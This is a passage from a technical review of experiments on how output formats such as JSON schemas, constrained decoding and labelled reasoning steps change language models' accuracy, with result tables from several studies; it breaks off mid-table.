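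Thinking did little to help with the writing assignments. The researchers requested essays in LaTeX and had GPT-5.2 judge their quality. The format lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 with it. Using a second call instead of thinking reduced the loss to 0.5 points. Qwen3-8B lost 13.7 points without thinking, 11.9 with it and 6.1 with a second call. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging usually changed the scores little, so the judge was not simply reacting to the markup. A model can finish a calculation while thinking, before the formatted output begins, but it still has to write the whole essay in LaTeX. This may explain why thinking helped more with calculation than with writing.

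*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen et al., 2026) delays the formatting within a single call. The prompt asks for reasoning in plain text and then a short answer in JSON. The model reasons freely until it tries to end its output or reaches a token limit. The software then turns on the grammar, and the model writes the JSON answer. This method switches only once, unlike CRANE, which turns its grammar on and off for every formula.

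*Constrained Decoding*, which shares several of that paper's authors, compares the method with reasoning inside a JSON field. Both versions used constrained decoding for the answer, and the thinking phase was off.

| Model and task | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 72% | 78% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 63% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 92% | 94% |
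| Llama 3 8B, last letters | 2% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B, last letters | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, last letters | 89% | 93% |

Free reasoning did at least as well for all nine models on GSM8K and for nine of ten on the letters task. The switch to JSON added fewer than 15 tokens. On the letters task, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens when it reasoned inside JSON and 157 when it reasoned freely. This supports the view that formats can hurt by shortening the reasoning. But the prompts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

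### Cases in which a format helped

Lee and colleagues found that a format raised accuracy in some of the combinations they tested, and they traced most of these gains to problems with the free-form outputs. On the four-choice science questions, SmolLM3-3B scored 23% in free form, which is worse than random guessing. Limiting it to valid answers raised the score without requiring better reasoning. Without a format, Olmo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the puzzles with little more than a guess, and requiring a reasoning section prevented this. When those near-guesses were excluded, three of the model's four gains on the puzzles disappeared.

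Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-form puzzle solutions with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues. Early mistakes then spread to later entries. The JSON format, with a text field for the reasoning, led it to work through the clues in order.

GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also did better on the puzzles in most formats, by as much as 13 points. Lee and colleagues read 100 cases per model in which only the formatted answer was right. Most of the free-form errors were reasoning mistakes, so easier answer extraction does not explain the gain. They think the template helped these models apply the clues more reliably. They also say that neither model gained on science or mathematics, but their own results show gains of 1 to 6 points for Grok in mathematics. A required reasoning section can thus prevent a model from skipping steps, although the benefit depended on how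 the model would otherwise have answered.

### A test that blames the decoder

Luv Verma's August 2026 book, *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports nearly the opposite result in a chapter called "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Verma tested three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, using five random seeds. The last two rows show the loss at each step in percentage points, so a negative number is a gain.

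| Condition | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Loss from request | -4.2 | -5.7 | 3.4 |
| Loss from decoder | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

These figures come from Verma's second run. In the first, Qwen3-8B's thinking phase was cut off, which lowered its free-form score to 27%, so Verma turned thinking off for every model in the second. Verma describes the constrained result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy, so the evidence that the decoder lowers scores substantially comes mainly from Llama-3.1-8B.

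Both Verma and Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with JSON and without thinking, which makes the disagreement easier to examine:

| Condition | Lee and colleagues, competition mathematics | *Inference for Reasoning Models*, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Free form | 84% | 91% |
| JSON requested | 75% | 95% |
| JSON enforced | 68% | 94% |

Task difficulty may explain part of the difference. GSM8K problems usually need fewer steps than competition problems, so a format that shortens the reasoning removes fewer of them. *Constrained Decoding* also reported 91% accuracy for this model on GSM8K with enforced JSON.

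The scoring method may also affect the results. In another chapter, Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K outputs with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 55% to 90%. If the scoring missed some correct free-form answers, a request for JSON would seem to improve the model simply by making its answers easier to find. Lee and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by replacing automatic extraction with a language-model judge in mathematics, and the average format tax fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

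Scoring can also hide the harm a constraint does to accuracy. *Constrained Decoding* tested open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same prompt with and without the constraint, and accuracy stayed the same or rose with the constraint. But it counted unparseable outputs as wrong. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 87% on GSM8K when it had to reason inside JSON, because almost none of its unconstrained outputs parsed. When outputs already had the correct layout, enforcing the layout alone made little difference.

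The more consistent gains in *Constrained Decoding* came from restricting the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters. In one case a model correctly identified the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the restriction changed this to "oyaa". Lee and colleagues, by contrast, marked right answers as correct even when the layout was broken, so repairing the layout could not raise scores, but any damage the constraint did to the reasoning could still lower them.

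The choice of models also differs. Lee and colleagues did not test a Llama model, and Schall and de Melo found in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that the effect of constrained decoding varies with a model's training. Across 11 models, it often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but frequently hurt instruction-tuned models on text-generation tasks.

The prompt can also greatly affect a Llama model's score. On the letters task, Llama 3 8B scored 2% in *Constrained Decoding*, where the prompt described the JSON fields but gave no examples. It scored 77% in Kurt's test with one worked example and 78% in Castillo's with three. All three tests used constrained JSON with a reasoning field, but their prompts and schemas differed in other ways.

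Verma's chapter describes the constraint only as a JSON grammar. A schema with no room for reasoning steps could explain Llama-3.1-8B's loss, but Qwen3-8B would then be unlikely to reach 94%. The grammar may instead have let the model choose the fields, and Llama may have written less reasoning or put the answer first, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 2024. To find out, researchers would have to run both models on GSM8K and on competition mathematics with the same prompts, schema and scoring, and keep the full outputs.

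## Controlled experiments: number of sections, model strength and timing

Most of the schemas tested so far had two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Developers often want more, such as a restatement of the problem, a plan and a final check. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy with two fields, but when Hengxin Fan gave the same model a seven-part schema in *Capacity, Not Format* (June 2026), its accuracy on hard mathematics fell by 36 percentage points.

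Fan's explanation is that following the format competes with solving the problem for the model's capacity, and a model that can barely solve the problem, unlike a strong one, has none to spare.

### The same seven sections in prose and in JSON

In outline, the full schema looks like this:

```
  problem_understanding   restatement, type, difficulty, key relationships
  known_values            name, number, unit and role of each value
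  unknown_values          name, unit and constraints of each unknown
  approach                strategy, operations in order, likely pitfalls
  step_by_step            for each step: description, operation, inputs,
                          result, unit, check
  verification            plausibility, another method, special cases
  final_answer            a number
```

The cafeteria problem has three known values and takes two steps, so a complete output would contain about 40 separate entries.

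A long list of instructions might lower accuracy regardless of syntax, so Fan wrote a control prompt that asks for the same content in prose. Fan describes this prompt as free of format constraints, but it requires seven "clearly labeled sections" that match the parts of the schema, which makes it a test of fixed headings. The experiment therefore compares free-form reasoning, reasoning under headings, and the same content in JSON or XML.

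Fan imposed all the formats by prompt alone, without constrained decoding. The 100 problems came from the hardest level of a competition mathematics set, and all had plain numerical answers. The table gives averages over three runs on the same problems, except for GPT-4o in XML, which had one run.

| Model | Free form | Seven prose sections | XML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
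| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 58.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Sonnet's accuracy barely changed. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini lost 8 or 9 points with prose sections and about 30 with JSON or XML. On GSM8K, where all four models scored at least 90% in free form, no format made a significant difference.

### From one reasoning field to the full schema

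Fan also varied the size of the schema. The smallest version had only an answer field. The next had a reasoning field and an answer, and a medium version had an approach, a list of steps and an answer. The prompts for these three were 73 to 177 characters long, compared with 1,774 for the full schema. Fan ran this experiment separately, so its free-form scores differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Free form | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps, answer | Full schema |
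|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 92% | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 90% | 90% | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 17% | 59% | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 54% | 58% | 47% | 36% |

No model lost more than a point with a single reasoning field. The losses came with the larger schemas, and Haiku's entire loss occurred between the medium schema and the full one.

Fan acknowledges that this gradient changes the prompt length, the number of fields and their nesting depth all at once. The type of field also changes. The two-field schema has one open text field for the reasoning, while the medium and full schemas require a number as the result of every step. That suits arithmetic, but a step such as factoring a polynomial has no numerical result. This may be one reason why GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points between the two-field and medium schemas, although the medium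 prompt was only 60 characters longer.

The answer-only schema fails for a different reason. It leaves no place to work out the answer, so GPT-4o dropped to 17% and recovered to 59% with a reasoning field. Fan therefore leaves this schema out of the argument about capacity.

Haiku and GPT-4o-mini may have done so well with the answer-only schema because they ignored the instruction to respond with only the JSON and wrote out steps first. Nothing forced them to obey the instruction, and Fan's scoring would still have found an answer that followed written steps. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% in a forced function call, where it could not write anything before the call, which fits this guess.

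### How much the token limit explains

A limit on output length can greatly change a score even when no format is required. For one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma changed only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59% of the outputs reached the limit and accuracy was 52%. With a limit of 512 tokens, 3% reached it and accuracy was 92%.

Fan's first experiments limited outputs to 2,048 tokens. That was enough for Haiku's free-form answers, but 49 of its 100 JSON outputs reached the limit, and 45 of those were wrong. Since Haiku's overall accuracy was about 53%, nearly all of the 51 complete outputs must have been correct. Those were probably the easier problems, because harder ones take more steps. Still, the pattern suggests that Haiku often ran out of tokens before it reached an answer.

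Raising the limit confirmed this:

| Haiku's output | Token limit | Outputs that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Full JSON schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Full JSON schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Full JSON schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

With the highest limit, Haiku recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points it had lost. The remaining 4.7-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the JSON score, which Fan gives as ±3.4 points.

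With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored higher in JSON than the 80.7% it scored with the prose-section control in the main experiment. Fan reports no truncation rate for the prose sections, so truncation could also explain some of their 8-point loss. Haiku's 28-point difference between prose and JSON is therefore mostly due to the JSON version needing more tokens.

By contrast, none of GPT-4o-mini's JSON outputs hit the token limit, and its accuracy rose only from 34% to 36% with four times as many tokens.

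### What "capacity" means for each model

Fan counts a used-up token limit as one form of exhausted capacity. That term is misleading for Haiku, because the developer sets the limit and can raise it. However, verbosity is a property of the model, and Haiku is verbose. On 77 hard problems that both Claude models solved in free form, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet used 94.

For GPT-4o-mini, "capacity" fits better, but Fan did not measure it directly. The median JSON output had 852 tokens, only 100 more than the median free-form answer, although it also had to include the restatement, the list of values, the plan and the checks. The calculation was therefore probably shorter, which would make this a case of shortened reasoning. The schema also requires the model to name its strategy before it calculates, and a bad choice could make the later steps wrong. Both problems could occur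 in a model with plenty of capacity.

To see what had gone wrong, Fan classified all 81 answers that were right in free form and wrong under the full schema:

| Error | Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reasoning steps | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Arithmetic mistake | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Wrong approach | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Premature answer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fan infers from Haiku's missing steps that the model cut the derivation short to fill in the remaining fields. But nearly half of Haiku's outputs hit the token limit, which would also leave steps missing. GPT-4o usually kept the right approach but miscalculated, which Fan attributes to divided attention. The cause of GPT-4o's 12-point loss is less clear, because Fan tested higher token limits only on Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

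Sonnet is the main example of a model with spare capacity. Its free-form accuracy was almost the same as Haiku's, so task accuracy cannot explain why it was protected from the effects of the format. Fan points to its short solutions, which leave more room for the schema. On a set of law, physics and philosophy questions, however, Sonnet's median free-form answer was 4 tokens long, enough for little more than the letter of the chosen option. Sonnet apparently answered many of these questions without writing out any steps, so a format had no visible reasoning to disturb.

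Sonnet's result on hard mathematics with the full schema also failed to replicate. It scored 93% in the original experiment, but 60% and 63% when Fan later ran that condition again. Its results in free form and with the smaller schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's servers and keeps the original figure.

Fan's explanation is possible, and several earlier runs were consistent with the 93% figure. But a general change in the service should have affected the other conditions too, and only the condition with the longest format changed. A loss of 30 points would be about as large as Haiku's, so the claim that strong models are immune depends on which runs one trusts. Even if Fan is right, a developer could see the same drop without having changed anything.

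Fan also tested the capacity hypothesis statistically, using 4,772 answers from the four models on four hard benchmarks. Capacity was measured as a model's average free-form accuracy on the other hard benchmarks. Models with lower capacity lost significantly more accuracy with JSON (p = 0.004). This supports the hypothesis, but with only four models, one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

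### Reasoning first and formatting later in one prompt

Lee and colleagues delayed the formatting by making a second call to the model. Fan delayed it with a single prompt that tells the model to solve the problem in natural language and then rewrite the solution as JSON.

| Model | Free form | Delayed JSON | Full schema from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 82% | 54% |
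| GPT-4o | 53% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 57% | 37% |

Fan calculated that the delay recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o did better with the delay than in free form, perhaps because the two-phase prompt gave it more guidance than the free-form prompt, which only asked it to think step by step.

However, the delayed version also had a much smaller schema, with only a restatement, a list of short steps and the answer. Haiku scored 86% without any delay using a similar schema, the medium one in the other experiment, so its recovery could come entirely from the smaller schema. The evidence that timing matters is better for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 57% with the delay and 47% with the medium schema, although these figures come from separate experiments.

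The answer's format seems to matter little once the reasoning is finished. In *Constrained Decoding*, six Qwen models reasoned freely about the last-letters task, then answered from the same reasoning in both plain text and JSON. Every model scored slightly higher with JSON, by 3 to 7 points without constrained decoding, although for some models the uncertainty was larger than the difference.

When GPT-4o-mini was forced to call a function, it could not reason before the call, and its calls had a median length of 328 tokens, less than half that of its free-form answers. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o, given the same choice, wrote both ordinary text and a function call on 70 of the problems and also scored 57%, about the same as its free-form score.

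The forced function call may not be the problem. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a function with two parameters, the first for reasoning and the second for the answer. They found no significant loss on any of eight tasks, and a gain of 3 points on the last-letters task. None of the eight was as hard as Fan's competition problems, so it is unclear whether a reasoning parameter would have helped GPT-4o-mini on those.

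### Does the difficulty of the task decide the loss?

If spare capacity matters, the loss should be largest on tasks that a model can only just solve. Fan suggests that a format is safe where free-form accuracy is above 90%. One of Fan's own results fits this rule poorly, because GPT-4o-mini scored 90% in free form on tracking shuffled objects but lost 24 points with JSON.

The effect also depends on the subject. With JSON, Haiku gained 15 points on law questions and lost 13 on physics questions. The schema for these tests had an extra field for analysing each option. Fan suggests that this field helps in law, where one can weigh the options separately, but hinders in physics, where each step of a derivation builds on the last. These results come from one run of 100 questions per subject and have no prose control. The gain in law could therefore come from the instruction to consider every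 option, in which case plain headings might work just as well.

Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, to see whether a stronger model would lose accuracy on harder problems. The model scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. Ten problems were right only in free form and three only in JSON. If the format had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so the result is not significant. The loss on 198 graduate-level science questions was 4.0 points, which is also not significant.

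Pooling the two sets gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan did this analysis after seeing the data and labels it exploratory. Adding a third set of 500 very hard problems, on which Opus scored only 29% in free form, makes the result non-significant again. Fan argues that a format can do little harm where a model already fails most of the problems. There is therefore only weak evidence of a small loss for Opus. When Fan turned on the thinking phase, Opus's JSON score on AIME rose to 94.7%.

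By contrast, Yuan and colleagues reported that the format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They used eight tasks and compared JSON, XML and YAML, another text format for data, with unstructured text. The unstructured prompt also asked for reasoning steps and a final answer, in the same words as the structured formats' field descriptions. They repeated each comparison with five system prompts, which gave the model roles such as teacher, chef or detective, and combined the results. This guards against an effect that appears with only one wording.

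The paper reaches the figure of 48 by counting each of 24 combinations of task and format twice, at two levels of statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, the format had a significant effect in two of the 24, and chance alone would produce about one. JSON lowered accuracy on object tracking from 99% to 97%, and YAML raised accuracy on the last-letters task from 94% to 98%.

A non-significant result also does not prove that there was no effect. On one task, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the task had only 40 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

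Difficulty explains only part of the disagreement with Fan. Both studies found no loss on GSM8K, which GPT-4o solves easily. In free form, GPT-4o got 25% of Yuan and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about computer networks right and 48% of their yes-or-no questions about credit decisions. Both scores are close to what guessing would give, so a format could hardly have lowered them. The most informative task asked whether statements about loan applicants were factually sound. GPT-4o got 69% of these 1,782 questions right in free form and 70% in JSON. On Fan's account, a loss should have appeared at that level.

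The number of sections explains more of the difference between the two studies. Yuan and colleagues used formats with only two fields, reasoning and answer. When Fan tested GPT-4o with the same two fields, it scored 59% on hard mathematics, compared with 56% in free form. The two studies' results therefore agree where they tested the same model with similar schemas. The large losses Fan reported occurred with a schema that Yuan and colleagues did not test.

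But two fields can sometimes lower accuracy. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 tracked seven objects correctly 98.5% of the time in free form and 85.9% of the time in JSON. The loss was smaller in YAML and smaller still in XML. Castillo and Fan each found that GPT-4o-mini also lost accuracy on object tracking. This task may be sensitive to format because the model has to update a list after every swap, and skipping one update is enough to make the answer wrong. Neither Fan nor Yuan and colleagues report whether JSON made the models skip updates, so this explanation is a guess. OpenAI's o3, which has a thinking phase, lost no accuracy on this task or the two others it was given.

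Verma attributed most of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy loss on GSM8K to constrained decoding, but Yuan and colleagues found a large loss without it. When they only requested JSON, accuracy fell from 84% to 60%, even among questions for which the model produced valid output. When they requested XML, it rose by one point. How much of the loss appears before decoding is constrained may therefore depend on the prompt.

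### A schema for diagnosing mistakes

A format can also affect how a model corrects itself. In a common method, the model answers a question, learns that the answer was wrong, writes a short reflection on the mistake and tries again. A known problem is that the model may use the reflection to justify its first error and then build further errors on it. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a fixed schema for the reflection would prevent this.

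Qwen3-8B had up to five attempts at each question, and the questions required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. In one condition, it wrote its reflections in free text. In the other, constrained decoding forced it to pick one of five error types, such as looking in the wrong paragraph or making a false inference, and then write a rule for the next attempt.

Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with free reflections and 38% with the schema, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). In 96 cases the model first diagnosed its answer as badly formatted, and for 58 questions it repeated this diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Zhou calls this pattern "structure snowballing", in which the model keeps adjusting the format of its answer without addressing the underlying error.

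The schema put the error type first, so the model had to choose one before describing what had gone wrong. A text field before the error type might have helped, but Zhou did not test one.

Two features of the experiment make the effect hard to judge. Zhou selected 55 questions that the free-text method had solved after at least one failed attempt and 45 that it had never solved. Some questions would move between these groups if the same method were run again, so part of the difference may come from the selection. The scoring also required an exact match with the expected answer, which Zhou considers the main reason why formatting dominated the diagnoses. In one example, the model answered "Three" instead of "three centuries", so the diagnosis of bad formatting was correct. The model with the schema then fixed its answer, while the model with free reflections noticed the discrepancy but wrote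 "Three" again.

### Many fields in newer models

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) provides the best evidence that a long schema need not lower accuracy. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano on four sets of logic problems. The models had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or, in three of the sets, uncertain. The schema required an analysis of the goal, a list of derivations with the premises behind each one, and a verdict. Canoğlu and Qara began each part with a free-text reasoning field to avoid the accuracy losses that Tam and colleagues had reported.

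They compared this schema with a chain of thought in a two-field format. Averaged over the five models, accuracy with the long schema was the same on the hardest set, at 65%, and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Individual models varied more. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 6 points lower with the long schema on the hardest set and 5 points higher on another. Because both versions had a format, the experiment measures the effect of the additional fields but not of the first two.

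Canoğlu and Qara's schema was as elaborate as Fan's in some respects, but it did not produce the same losses. The reasoning fields, the newer models or the tasks may explain the difference. Testing Fan's schema with a free-text field at the start of each part would help to separate these explanations.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) offers a smaller piece of evidence from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to make decisions based on people's stated preferences. Replacing the original output instructions with explicit JSON requirements raised its accuracy from 95.5% to 98.3%. The gain came from one of the four task types, in which correct answers rose from 231 to 264 out of 270. In the other three, the number stayed the same or fell by one. The clearer instructions may have helped with that one task, but they did not improve the model's reasoning in general.

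No published experiment appears to have compared a single reasoning field with many sections on models released since mid-2026, so it is unknown whether the leading models of December 2026 would lose any accuracy with a schema like Fan's. A thinking phase should partly protect them, as it seemed to do for Opus 4.7 and o3.

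## Experiments in which labelled steps raise accuracy

In several experiments, models answered more questions correctly when they had to write their reasoning in labelled steps. The gain need not come from the label itself. Some labels only mark text the model would have written anyway, such as a "Reasoning" heading above the calculation in the apple problem. Others ask for a step the model might have skipped. A "Facts" section requires the model to write down that the cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6, and a model that has just written "used 20" is less likely to subtract 2. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' logic puzzles, a required reasoning section kept one model from guessing.

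If the step itself improves accuracy, rather than its label, a plain sentence asking for the step might work just as well. A fair test of the labels therefore has to keep the steps, length and worked examples the same.

### Linking the answer to the facts

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model first rewrites the question and puts numbered tags around the important facts. It then writes its reasoning and puts the same tags around the phrases that use those facts. For the apple problem, the output might look like this:

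```
  Reformatted Question: A cafeteria has <fact1>23 apples</fact1>. It
  <fact2>uses 20 for lunch</fact2> and <fact3>buys 6 more</fact3>.
  How many are left?

  Answer: After lunch, <fact1>23</fact1> - <fact2>20</fact2> = 3 are left.
  With the <fact3>6 new apples</fact3>, the cafeteria has 9.
```

An interface can turn the tags into coloured highlights, which the researchers also tested with human readers.

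Each prompt included eight worked examples. The prompts for ordinary chain of thought used the same questions and answers without the tags, so the examples were well matched. The highlighted outputs were longer, however, because the model also had to write out the question. On one reading task, they averaged 469 tokens, of which 361 were the rewritten question, while ordinary reasoning averaged 62.

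The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. The results cover 22 tasks, but only 14 for GPT-4o.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Models | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Question answering and reading | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Long or very hard questions | 5 | 4 | 2.0 |
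| Altered puzzles and mathematics problems | 3 | 4 | 9.0 |

The paper gives the last gain as 11.4 points, but it miscalculated one model's average, and the individual scores work out to 9.0.

The altered problems are familiar ones with a changed or added condition. In one, the task is to find the largest value of ab²c³d⁴ when the four numbers add up to 10, but an added condition sets a to 10 and the others to 0, so the answer is 0. With ordinary chain of thought, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved the familiar problem without using the added condition. With the highlighted format, it used the condition and answered correctly. Listing the facts should prevent this kind of mistake, and the largest gains came on the altered problems.

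Agreement between runs also rose. Nguyen and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Flash five times on each of five tasks and counted the questions that got the same answer every time. The share of such questions rose on every task, by 2.5 to 11.2 percentage points. The largest rise, from 51% to 62%, was on a task about putting seven objects in order.

Consistent answers were sometimes wrong. On a task about spatial relations, the five highlighted answers agreed on 97% of questions, but neither Gemini model scored above 65%. The model must therefore have given the same wrong answer five times on about a third of the questions.

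### Separating the repeated question from the tags

The gains could come from the tags or from repeating the question, so Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts separately on six tasks, with all the models except GPT-4o. The table shows the average gain over ordinary chain of thought in percentage points.

| What the model wrote | All six tasks | Without AQUA |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated question, no tags | 1.7 | 1.9 |
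| Repeated question, tags in the question only | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Repeated question, tags in the reasoning only | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Repeated question, tags in both | 4.1 | 3.5 |

The last column leaves out AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions with erratic results. Repeating the question raised one Gemini model's AQUA score from 72.5% to 97% and lowered the other's from 83% to 70%. Part of these changes may have little to do with reasoning, since one model gave no answer to 7.7% of the AQUA questions under ordinary chain of thought.

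Repetition alone therefore accounts for roughly half of the gain. Tags in only one place add little, but tags in both places, which link each fact to its use, add one or two points more. In a larger test of the two Gemini models on 17 tasks, repetition gained 0.5 points and the full method 1.8, but scores varied from run to run by about as much as the full method's gain.

Repetition can help because a model processes the beginning of a question before it has seen the end, but it can process a second copy with the whole question available. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models the prompt twice. Accuracy rose for every model tested without step-by-step reasoning. Padding the input with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length was not the cause. The effect may be smaller when a model also writes a chain of thought, as models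 did in the highlighting experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues then moved the tags in the worked answers to random phrases but left the rewritten questions and their tags unchanged. Accuracy was 2.13 points lower than with correct tags but still 1.21 points higher than with ordinary chain of thought.

The remaining gain might mean that tags help wherever they are placed, but repetition could also explain all of it, since the gain is no larger than what repetition alone produced in the other test. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models placed their own tags sensibly despite the bad examples. To decide between repetition and sensible placement, one would have to compare scrambled tags with an untagged repeated question on the same tasks, and check where the models put their tags.

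The wording of the tags may matter too. In a small test, GPT-4o scored 59% on the spatial task with tags named "fact", and 54% to 56% with tags named "data", "key_fact" or "important". The task had 200 questions, so the differences are six to ten answers.

These results don't show whether the method would help the leading models of December 2026, which may already go over the facts in a thinking phase.

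### Testing each element of a rule

Lawyers often break a legal rule into conditions, called elements, and check them one at a time. *Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) turns this practice into a six-step prompt. The prompt first labels the rule, the facts and the question. The model then lists the elements, writes an expression that combines them, answers a question about each element, puts the answers into the expression and evaluates it.

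One test case concerns a computer repairman who lives in Arizona and works in Oregon and two other states. While travelling to a job in Washington, he is in a car crash in Oregon, and the other person sues him there. The model has to decide whether the Oregon court has jurisdiction over him. In shortened form, GPT-3.5 reasoned as follows:

```
  A: the defendant lives in the state                      false
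  B: the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state  true
  C: the claim arises out of those contacts                true

  Rule:    A or (B and C)
  Result:  false or (true and true) = true
```

The labelled steps ensure that the model gives a verdict on every element, but not that the verdict is sound. With these steps, the model accepted C only because the crash had happened in Oregon. With an ordinary chain of thought, the same model answered no, because the crash was unrelated to the repair business.

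Servantez and colleagues tested four models, now long outdated, on eight tasks involving three legal rules. The table shows accuracy averaged over the rules.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 76% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| One example of chain of thought | 70% | 89% | 72% | 46% |
| One example of Chain of Logic | 87% | 92% | 75% | 63% |

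Every model did worse with the ordinary chain-of-thought example than with no example, so chain of thought is a weak baseline here. Compared with the prompt without an example, GPT-3.5 gained 11 points from Chain of Logic, while the other models gained only about 2 or less. GPT-3.5 gained most on tasks that required adding up sums of money, including 36 points on one of them, probably because the steps led it to write out additions it had been skipping.

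To see which steps mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and tested GPT-3.5 on the jurisdiction rule from the example above.

| Step removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Labels for the rule, facts and question | 25.9 |
| List of elements | 12.9 |
| Expression that combines them | 14.8 |
| Question and answer for each element | 49.3 |
| Answers put into the expression | 5.5 |
| Result worked out | 3.7 |

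In most rows, the step is removed along with its label, so the losses show which steps the model needs but don't isolate the effect of the labels. In the first row, the rule, facts and question stay in the prompt and lose only their labels. A loss of 26 points there would be strong evidence that labels help in the input, but not that they help in the model's own reasoning.

The table may name the wrong task for these figures. The jurisdiction task has 50 questions, so each answer should be worth exactly two points, but most of the losses are not multiples of two. They would fit another task in the paper, which has 54 questions. On either task, the last two losses amount to only two or three answers.

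A similar approach still raised accuracy in Ugare and Chandra's *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026). Without running the code, models judged whether two changes to a program were equivalent. They had to state their premises, trace how the code would run and derive a conclusion. Accuracy rose from 78% with ordinary reasoning to 88%. Ordinary reasoning can omit the trace, so the tracing may have caused the gain, as the additions may have for GPT-3.5.

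### The same reasoning with and without tags

A better way to isolate the labels is to train a model on the same reasoning with and without them. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLaVA-CoT* with a model that answers questions about images. They had GPT-4o write about 99,000 training answers in four tagged stages: a summary of the task, a caption describing the relevant parts of the image, the reasoning and a conclusion. They then trained Llama 3.2 11B Vision on three versions of the data.

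| Training | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.6 |
| Questions with their original answers | 59.0 |
| Four stages without tags | 60.9 |
| Four stages with tags | 62.4 |

The last two versions differ only in the tags, so the tags account for 1.5 of the 5.8 points gained. Most of the improvement came from training on the questions and the written stages. With tags, the model did better on five of the six benchmarks and slightly worse on the sixth, which uses science diagrams. Xu and colleagues call the tags essential, but they report only one training run per version, so chance could account for some of the 1.5 points.

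The tags also let software detect where each stage ends. Xu and colleagues used this to generate several versions of a stage, keep the best, and go back a stage if none was good enough. This raised the average score to 65.5 but required much more computation.

A robotics experiment found a larger effect. Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Think, Act*, trained a model that writes its reasoning before it moves a robot arm. The reasoning has three fields: the subtasks, the positions of the relevant objects and a rough path for the arm. For comparison, they used the same automatically generated annotations to train a version that reasons in free form. The table shows success rates on four simulated tasks, each named after the object involved.

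| Reasoning | Spoon | Carrot | Cube | Eggplant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
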